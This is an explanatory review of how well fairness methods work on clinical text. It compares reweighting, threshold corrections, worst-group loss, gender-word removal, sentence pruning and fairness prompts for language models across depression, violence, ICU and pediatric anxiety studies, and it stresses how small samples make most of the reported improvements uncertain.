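Researchers have tried reweighting, threshold methods, worst-group loss and fairness prompts on clinical text, usually in separate studies with different patients. Several gaps between groups narrowed, but the depression samples are so small that most of the changes could be due to chance.

### Reweighting and thresholds on hospital notes

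Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues (2024) tested the tabular methods most directly, in *Fairness in AI-Based Mental Health*. They trained classifiers to predict from Dutch notes whether a psychiatric inpatient would become violent within four weeks of admission. They trained others to decide whether an American intensive care patient's notes showed depression, counting antidepressant prescriptions and self-harm attempts as signs of it. Physicians and clinical researchers had labelled the American notes by reading them, so this task can't reveal depression that the hospital's doctors overlooked.

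The violence data covered 4,280 admissions, and 12% of the men and 8% of the women became violent. The depression data had only 715 notes, and 33% of the notes about men and 39% of those about women showed depression. For each text, the researchers averaged the word embeddings and trained a small classifier on the average. The embeddings stayed fixed, so the study can't show whether weights would lose their effect in a fine-tuned language model.

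The table gives the lower of the two sexes' rates divided by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates.

| | Violence: TPR | Violence: FPR | Depression: TPR | Depression: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Reject option | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Separate model for each sex | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Copies with gendered words swapped | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
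| Gendered words made neutral | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

When predicting violence, the uncorrected classifier flagged men more often than women, both among patients who became violent and among those who didn't. Reweighting and the reject option, which changes predictions only for uncertain cases, significantly narrowed both differences. Reweighting did this without lowering overall accuracy, while the reject option lowered accuracy somewhat on both tasks.

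For depression, no method significantly changed the TPR ratio. One reason is that men and women had similar base rates, so the weights were close to 1. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives depressed men a weight of 1.09 and depressed women 0.90, compared with 0.80 for violent men and 1.32 for violent women in the violence data.

There may also have been no real TPR gap between men and women for debiasing to close. Sogancioglu and colleagues split the data into ten parts and tested on one part at a time, so each test included about 13 depressed men and 12 depressed women. If they divided the lower TPR by the higher one in each test, as their significance calculations suggest, a classifier with the same true TPR for both sexes would average about 0.8 rather than 1. With so few people, chance alone would make the two measured TPRs differ in almost every test.

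The researchers also asked eight psychiatrists and psychologists which gaps mattered. All six who considered the violence task wanted equal false positive rates, because a flag could lead to medication or restrictions on a patient's social activities. For depression, where a flag would only alert staff, the clinicians most often preferred equal opportunity. They did not want to give up accuracy for either.

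On this basis, Sogancioglu and colleagues recommend reweighting for the violence task. But the interviews also produced a warning against equalizing rates by missing more violence among men, since men's aggression is typically more physical. Reweighting could have this effect because it makes violent men count less in training. The published ratios don't show whether the classifier found more violent women or fewer violent men.

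Adjusting a model after training has had mixed results for classifiers that detect substance misuse in clinical notes. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* describes an audit of a classifier for opioid misuse. The classifier missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among white patients, and recalibrating its scores removed this gap with little change in other errors. But recalibration did little or nothing to correct a classifier for unhealthy alcohol use that underestimated Hispanic patients' risk. According to the review, such evaluations are still uncommon.

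### The same patients in tables and in notes

Comparing a study of tabular data with a study of notes can't show whether text makes a method less effective, because the patients and outcomes differ too. *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP* (Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2020) came closest to solving this problem by using intensive care records that include both measurements and notes. One network processed 17 clinical measurements over time, a second processed the notes, and a logistic regression combined their scores.

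The main tasks were to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of a stay and to identify 25 conditions, such as pneumonia and kidney failure. The researchers applied Hardt and colleagues' correction for equalized odds to each network and to their combination. They compared patients by sex, ethnicity and type of insurance.

The correction generally narrowed the gaps in TPR and FPR, whether the predictions came from measurements, notes or both, as one would expect of a method that uses only a model's outputs. It also reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

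Part of that loss arises because Chen and colleagues, in the experiments they show in detail, applied the correction to yes-or-no flags instead of scores. Flags can't rank one flagged patient above another, so their AUC is lower than that of the underlying scores even before any correction. When the researchers used scores, the loss was smaller, but fairness also improved less.

The correction sometimes widened a gap. For example, it widened the gap in TPR between insurance types when predicting death with the network that used measurements, so text was not the cause. Small groups are a more likely explanation. The test data included only 33 patients who paid for their own care and 60 Asian patients. About 11% of all test patients died. At that rate, these groups would have had about four and seven deaths, so thresholds chosen to equalise TPRs would depend on very few patients.

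Chen and colleagues also tried a method that works only on text, removing the directions associated with race or gender from the word embeddings. For disorders of fat metabolism, this narrowed the racial gaps and improved the AUC. For deaths in hospital, it slightly widened the TPR gap between insurance groups, and the AUC of the notes-only model fell from 0.84 to 0.79. (The researchers removed race from the embeddings here as a stand-in for insurance.)

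Adding notes to the measurements made predictions more accurate but did not by itself reduce the largest TPR gap. However, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026), a study of 3,828 visits to children's emergency departments, reports that detection varied less between groups when it combined notes with detailed records than when it used only diagnosis codes and the main complaint. Those codes were poor at finding self-harm, so the notes had more room to improve detection.

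### Changing the loss on depression interviews

The main experiment on depression with a fine-tuned language model is by Junias and colleagues, who used transcripts of interviews designed to help diagnose psychological distress. They compared 101 men with 85 women. Only 19 of the men and 23 of the women were labeled as depressed, based on a depression questionnaire.

They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text about mental health. The interviews were too long for the model, so they split each one into overlapping 300-word passages and took a majority vote of the predictions. They then tried two of the in-processing methods, worst-group loss and a penalty on the difference between groups' losses.

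The table shows the results by sex. The false positive rates follow from the published true positive rates and balanced accuracies.

| | TPR, men | TPR, women | FPR, men | FPR, women | Balanced accuracy, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.73 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.70 / 0.73 |
| Loss penalty | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.59 |

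With worst-group loss, the model found far more depressed people of both sexes, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.14 to 0.08. But it also wrongly flagged about a third of healthy people. Balanced accuracy improved by four points for men and hardly at all for women, so most of the change came from flagging more people.

The new loss may not have caused this. To correct the imbalance in the data, the researchers reduced each combination of sex and depression status to 19 people, so half of the people in the training sample were depressed. Training on such a sample raises everyone's scores, as balanced weights do with tabular data.

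The uncorrected model's sample was apparently not balanced. Its precision and error rates imply that about 18% of the men and 28% of the women in its test set were depressed, close to the shares in the full data. The same calculation for both corrected models gives about 50%. The comparison therefore seems to mix the effect of balancing the sample with the effect of the loss. To separate them, the researchers would also have to train a model with the ordinary loss on the balanced sample.

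The balanced sample also makes the corrected models look more precise than they would be in practice. Junias and colleagues report that the model trained with worst-group loss has a precision of 69% for men. The same error rates in the full group of 101 men would produce about 14 correct flags and 26 false alarms, a precision of 35%. The uncorrected model would produce about seven correct flags and four false alarms.

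The loss penalty scored best on the researchers' own fairness measure, which compares only true positive rates. By race, it detected depression in 98% of depressed Black and white participants and 100% of depressed Hispanic participants. But it also flagged about 84% of the healthy people in each group as depressed, and its balanced accuracy was about 0.57, not much better than guessing.

The researchers' method for choosing the penalty strength encouraged this. They tried five values and chose the one with the smallest TPR gap on validation data. A model that flags everyone has no TPR gap, so this rule favours values that make the model flag nearly everyone. Choosing by balanced accuracy among models with an acceptable gap would have avoided the problem.

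Worst-group loss had less extreme results by race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, no correction | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| TPR, worst-group loss | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| FPR, no correction | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| FPR, worst-group loss | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Detection improved for Black and Hispanic participants, but the model missed more depressed white participants and raised more false alarms among healthy white participants. The researchers say they did not balance the sample for this comparison because doing so would have made it too small. Yet the published figures imply that nearly half of the white participants in the corrected results were depressed, compared with 27% in the full data. The samples before and after correction therefore seem to differ in this comparison too.

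### How many depressed people does a test need?

Even with matching samples, the interview dataset would be too small to show whether the methods work. The uncorrected model's TPR for Hispanic participants was zero, but only three of them were depressed. A classifier that detects half of all depressed Hispanic people would miss all three one time in eight.

The standard error gives the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a TPR measured on n depressed people, it is

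standard error = √[TPR × (1 − TPR) / n]

If the true TPR is 0.7, the standard error of its estimate is 0.26 for 3 people, 0.11 for 19, 0.07 for 40 and 0.02 for 400. A gap between two groups is more uncertain because it includes the error in both rates. The original gap of 0.14 between men and women has a 95% interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with a model that detects depression better in men.

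The published statistics make the results look much more certain than they are. With worst-group loss, the standard deviation of the men's TPR is 0.01, and the difference between the sexes is significant at the 0.001 level. These figures measure variation over ten random samples, but all ten contained the same 19 depressed men because the data included no others. The small variation shows that the result is stable for those men, but doesn't show whether it would hold for others.

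Measuring a gap in true positive rate to within 10 percentage points requires about 160 depressed people in each group, and measuring it to within 5 points requires about 650. The rate of depression among the Hispanic participants was 3 in 28, so finding 160 depressed Hispanic people at that rate would mean interviewing about 1,500.

### Prompting a language model to be fair

Large language models are attractive when data are scarce because they need few or no training examples. Junias and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, one, three or five labelled interviews and asked it to classify another. They compared three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a decision. The guided prompt also listed signs of depression in language, such as frequent use of "I" and negative emotion words. The ethical prompt added instructions to avoid stereotypes and treat people equally regardless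 of gender, race and other characteristics.

The table shows averages over 20 trials.

| Examples | Prompt | TPR, men | TPR, women | Balanced accuracy, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.69 / 0.79 |
| 1 | Guided | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 / 0.78 |
| 1 | Ethical | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| 3 | Plain | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.76 |
| 3 | Ethical | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
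| 5 | Plain | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
| 5 | Ethical | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the uncorrected Mental-RoBERTa and had a smaller equal opportunity gap even with the plain prompt. With one example, the ethical prompt reduced the gap from 0.07 to 0.03, and the researchers conclude that it mitigates gender bias in this setting. They also report that the difference between men and women was significant with the other two prompts but not with this one. However, their table gives p-values of 0.070 and 0.088 for the other two, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 0.04 reduction is also smaller than the effect of detecting one more of the 19 depressed men.

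Despite the small gaps in TPR, false alarms were more common among men than women. With one example and the plain prompt, the published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 36% of healthy men and 23% of healthy women. The ethical prompt raised these rates to about 38% and 27%. With five examples, the ethical prompt made the TPRs almost equal, but the model wrongly flagged about 58% of healthy men and 49% of healthy women.

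Prompting had no consistent effect on racial gaps. When the prompt included one example, the TPRs of Black and white participants differed by 0.26 with both the plain and the ethical wording. Balanced accuracy was highest for Black participants, at 0.84, compared with 0.66 for white participants. Mental-RoBERTa, before correction, had been slightly more accurate for white participants. The groups are so small that this reversal may be due to either the model or chance.

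Earlier results on the same interviews conflict with these on gender too. *Underneath the Numbers* (Spitale, Cheong and Gunes, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard in late 2023 on this collection and an extended version of it. The models often did better for men than for women. LLaMA 2 had the most equal results, with a TPR for women 1.04 times that for men on the original collection, but GPT-3.5 was the most accurate. The paper also tried prompts that stated the participant's gender, which shows how a model responds to that information but is not a debiasing method.

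All of these models are now outdated, and no study appears to have repeated the depression-interview prompts with current models. Researchers are still working out how to measure the problem. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (September 2026) notes that few studies can separate the effect of a patient's demographic details from that of the clinical content, so it uses pairs of case descriptions in which the clinical content is the same. Such pairs could show whether a prompt stops a model from reacting to a stated gender, but not whether the model understands how men and women describe their own symptoms.

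### Removing gendered words from notes

A hospital might instead try to hide the patient's sex. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a note must be removed before a language model can no longer predict the patient's sex. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true sex, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

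On a set of about 1,300 documents, BERT reached a correlation of 0.94 after one pass through the training data. When the researchers deleted 20 obvious words, such as common pronouns, the correlation fell to −0.06. But it recovered to 0.88 when they trained the model for ten passes on the edited notes, which still contained enough other clues that the model needed longer to learn. A version of BERT pretrained on clinical notes recovered only to 0.56.

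Their own method finds the clues automatically. It ranks words by frequency, separately for notes about women and notes about men, then deletes the words whose ranks differ most. In a much larger set of intensive care notes, deleting the top 268 words reduced the correlation from above 0.9 to about 0.2. Predictions for most of the ten most common conditions hardly changed, even when more words were deleted. The exception was urinary tract infection, which is more common in women and which the model had predicted poorly even before any words were deleted.

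These results show that a classifier can do without many gendered words, but not that removing them makes its errors more equal. The evidence on mental health notes suggests that it doesn't. When Sogancioglu and colleagues swapped the gendered words in each note, the uncorrected classifier changed its prediction for 8% of the violence notes and 4% of the depression notes. Making all the notes gender-neutral reduced both figures to zero, because there were no gendered words left to swap, but it left the TPR ratio for depression at 0.79.

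Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, using children's notes and a fully fine-tuned language model. The study was published in *Communications Medicine* in March 2026, according to Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that supplied the notes. The researchers trained separate models for ages 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 to predict an anxiety diagnosis from earlier notes. According to the 2025 preprint, the models missed on average 45% of the girls and 36% of the boys who were later diagnosed.

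This gap widened slightly, from 9 to about 10 percentage points, when the researchers replaced names in the training notes with labels such as "person1" and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". They did not edit the test notes, so the models still saw names and pronouns there. This makes the test less conclusive than one in which the hospital also edits every new note.

### Dropping uninformative sentences

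The children's data are a useful test because different base rates can't explain the gap. The researchers matched each child with anxiety to one of the same age and sex without it, so half of the boys and half of the girls had anxiety. Kamiran and Calders's weights would therefore all be 1 and change nothing.

Ive and colleagues suspected the content of the notes instead. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average and more often came from specialists, such as neurologists, while girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. The difference in length is unlikely to matter much, because the models read only the first 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of each child's notes, which reduced the average text to about 730 words for boys and 725 for girls.

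To even out the content, the researchers gave every word a score that is high if it appears often in one child's notes but rarely in other children's. They then removed the 20% of sentences with the lowest average scores and retrained the models. They calculated that this cut the gap in missed cases by 27%. Removing 20% of sentences at random did not narrow the gap.

The average hides very different results at each age:

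| Age | Missed, boys | Missed, girls | False alarms, boys | False alarms, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% → 34% | 37% → 36% | 61% → 55% | 52% → 49% |
| 8 | 58% → 42% | 62% → 42% | 14% → 44% | 17% → 35% |
| 10 | 28% → 27% | 36% → 41% | 37% → 41% | 51% → 43% |
| 12 | 28% → 39% | 36% → 48% | 48% → 37% | 36% → 26% |
| 15 | 42% → 36% | 55% → 43% | 26% → 44% | 24% → 35% |

At age 5, the gap between boys and girls almost disappeared, but mainly because the model missed more boys, which is close to pure levelling down. At ages 8 and 15, the models missed fewer children of both sexes but raised many more false alarms. At ages 10 and 12, the gap widened.

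Some of these changes probably have nothing to do with which sentences were removed. At age 12, removing sentences at random raised the share of boys missed from 28% to 44%, a larger change than the researchers' method caused. Retraining can evidently change how readily a model flags children, which affects both missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy was only about 60% throughout, so many children must have had scores near the threshold, where a small shift changes many decisions.

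Each test set had about 850 to 1,280 children, half of them cases, so the gap at any one age is uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way. The average gap over the five ages is uncertain by about 4 points. The original gap of 9 points is therefore probably real, but an improvement of 2 to 3 points could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for an improvement by race is even weaker. Before correction, the models missed 40% of cases among white children and 45% among others. Ive and colleagues report that removing sentences and neutralising gendered words together reduced the racial gap by 3.4 points on average. They seem to have counted a gap in either direction as bias, so this average includes age 10, where the original model had missed more white children. After correction, the models missed an average of 42% of cases among white children and 48% among others, so detection was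 slightly worse for both groups and the gap between the averages did not shrink.

Setting a separate threshold for each group might have worked better, although the researchers did not try it. For 15-year-old girls, retraining the model lowered the rate of missed cases by 12 percentage points and raised the rate of false alarms by 11 points, while accuracy stayed at 61%. Lowering the girls' threshold on the original model would probably have had much the same effect. It would also have kept the boys' accuracy at 66%, whereas retraining reduced it to 60%.
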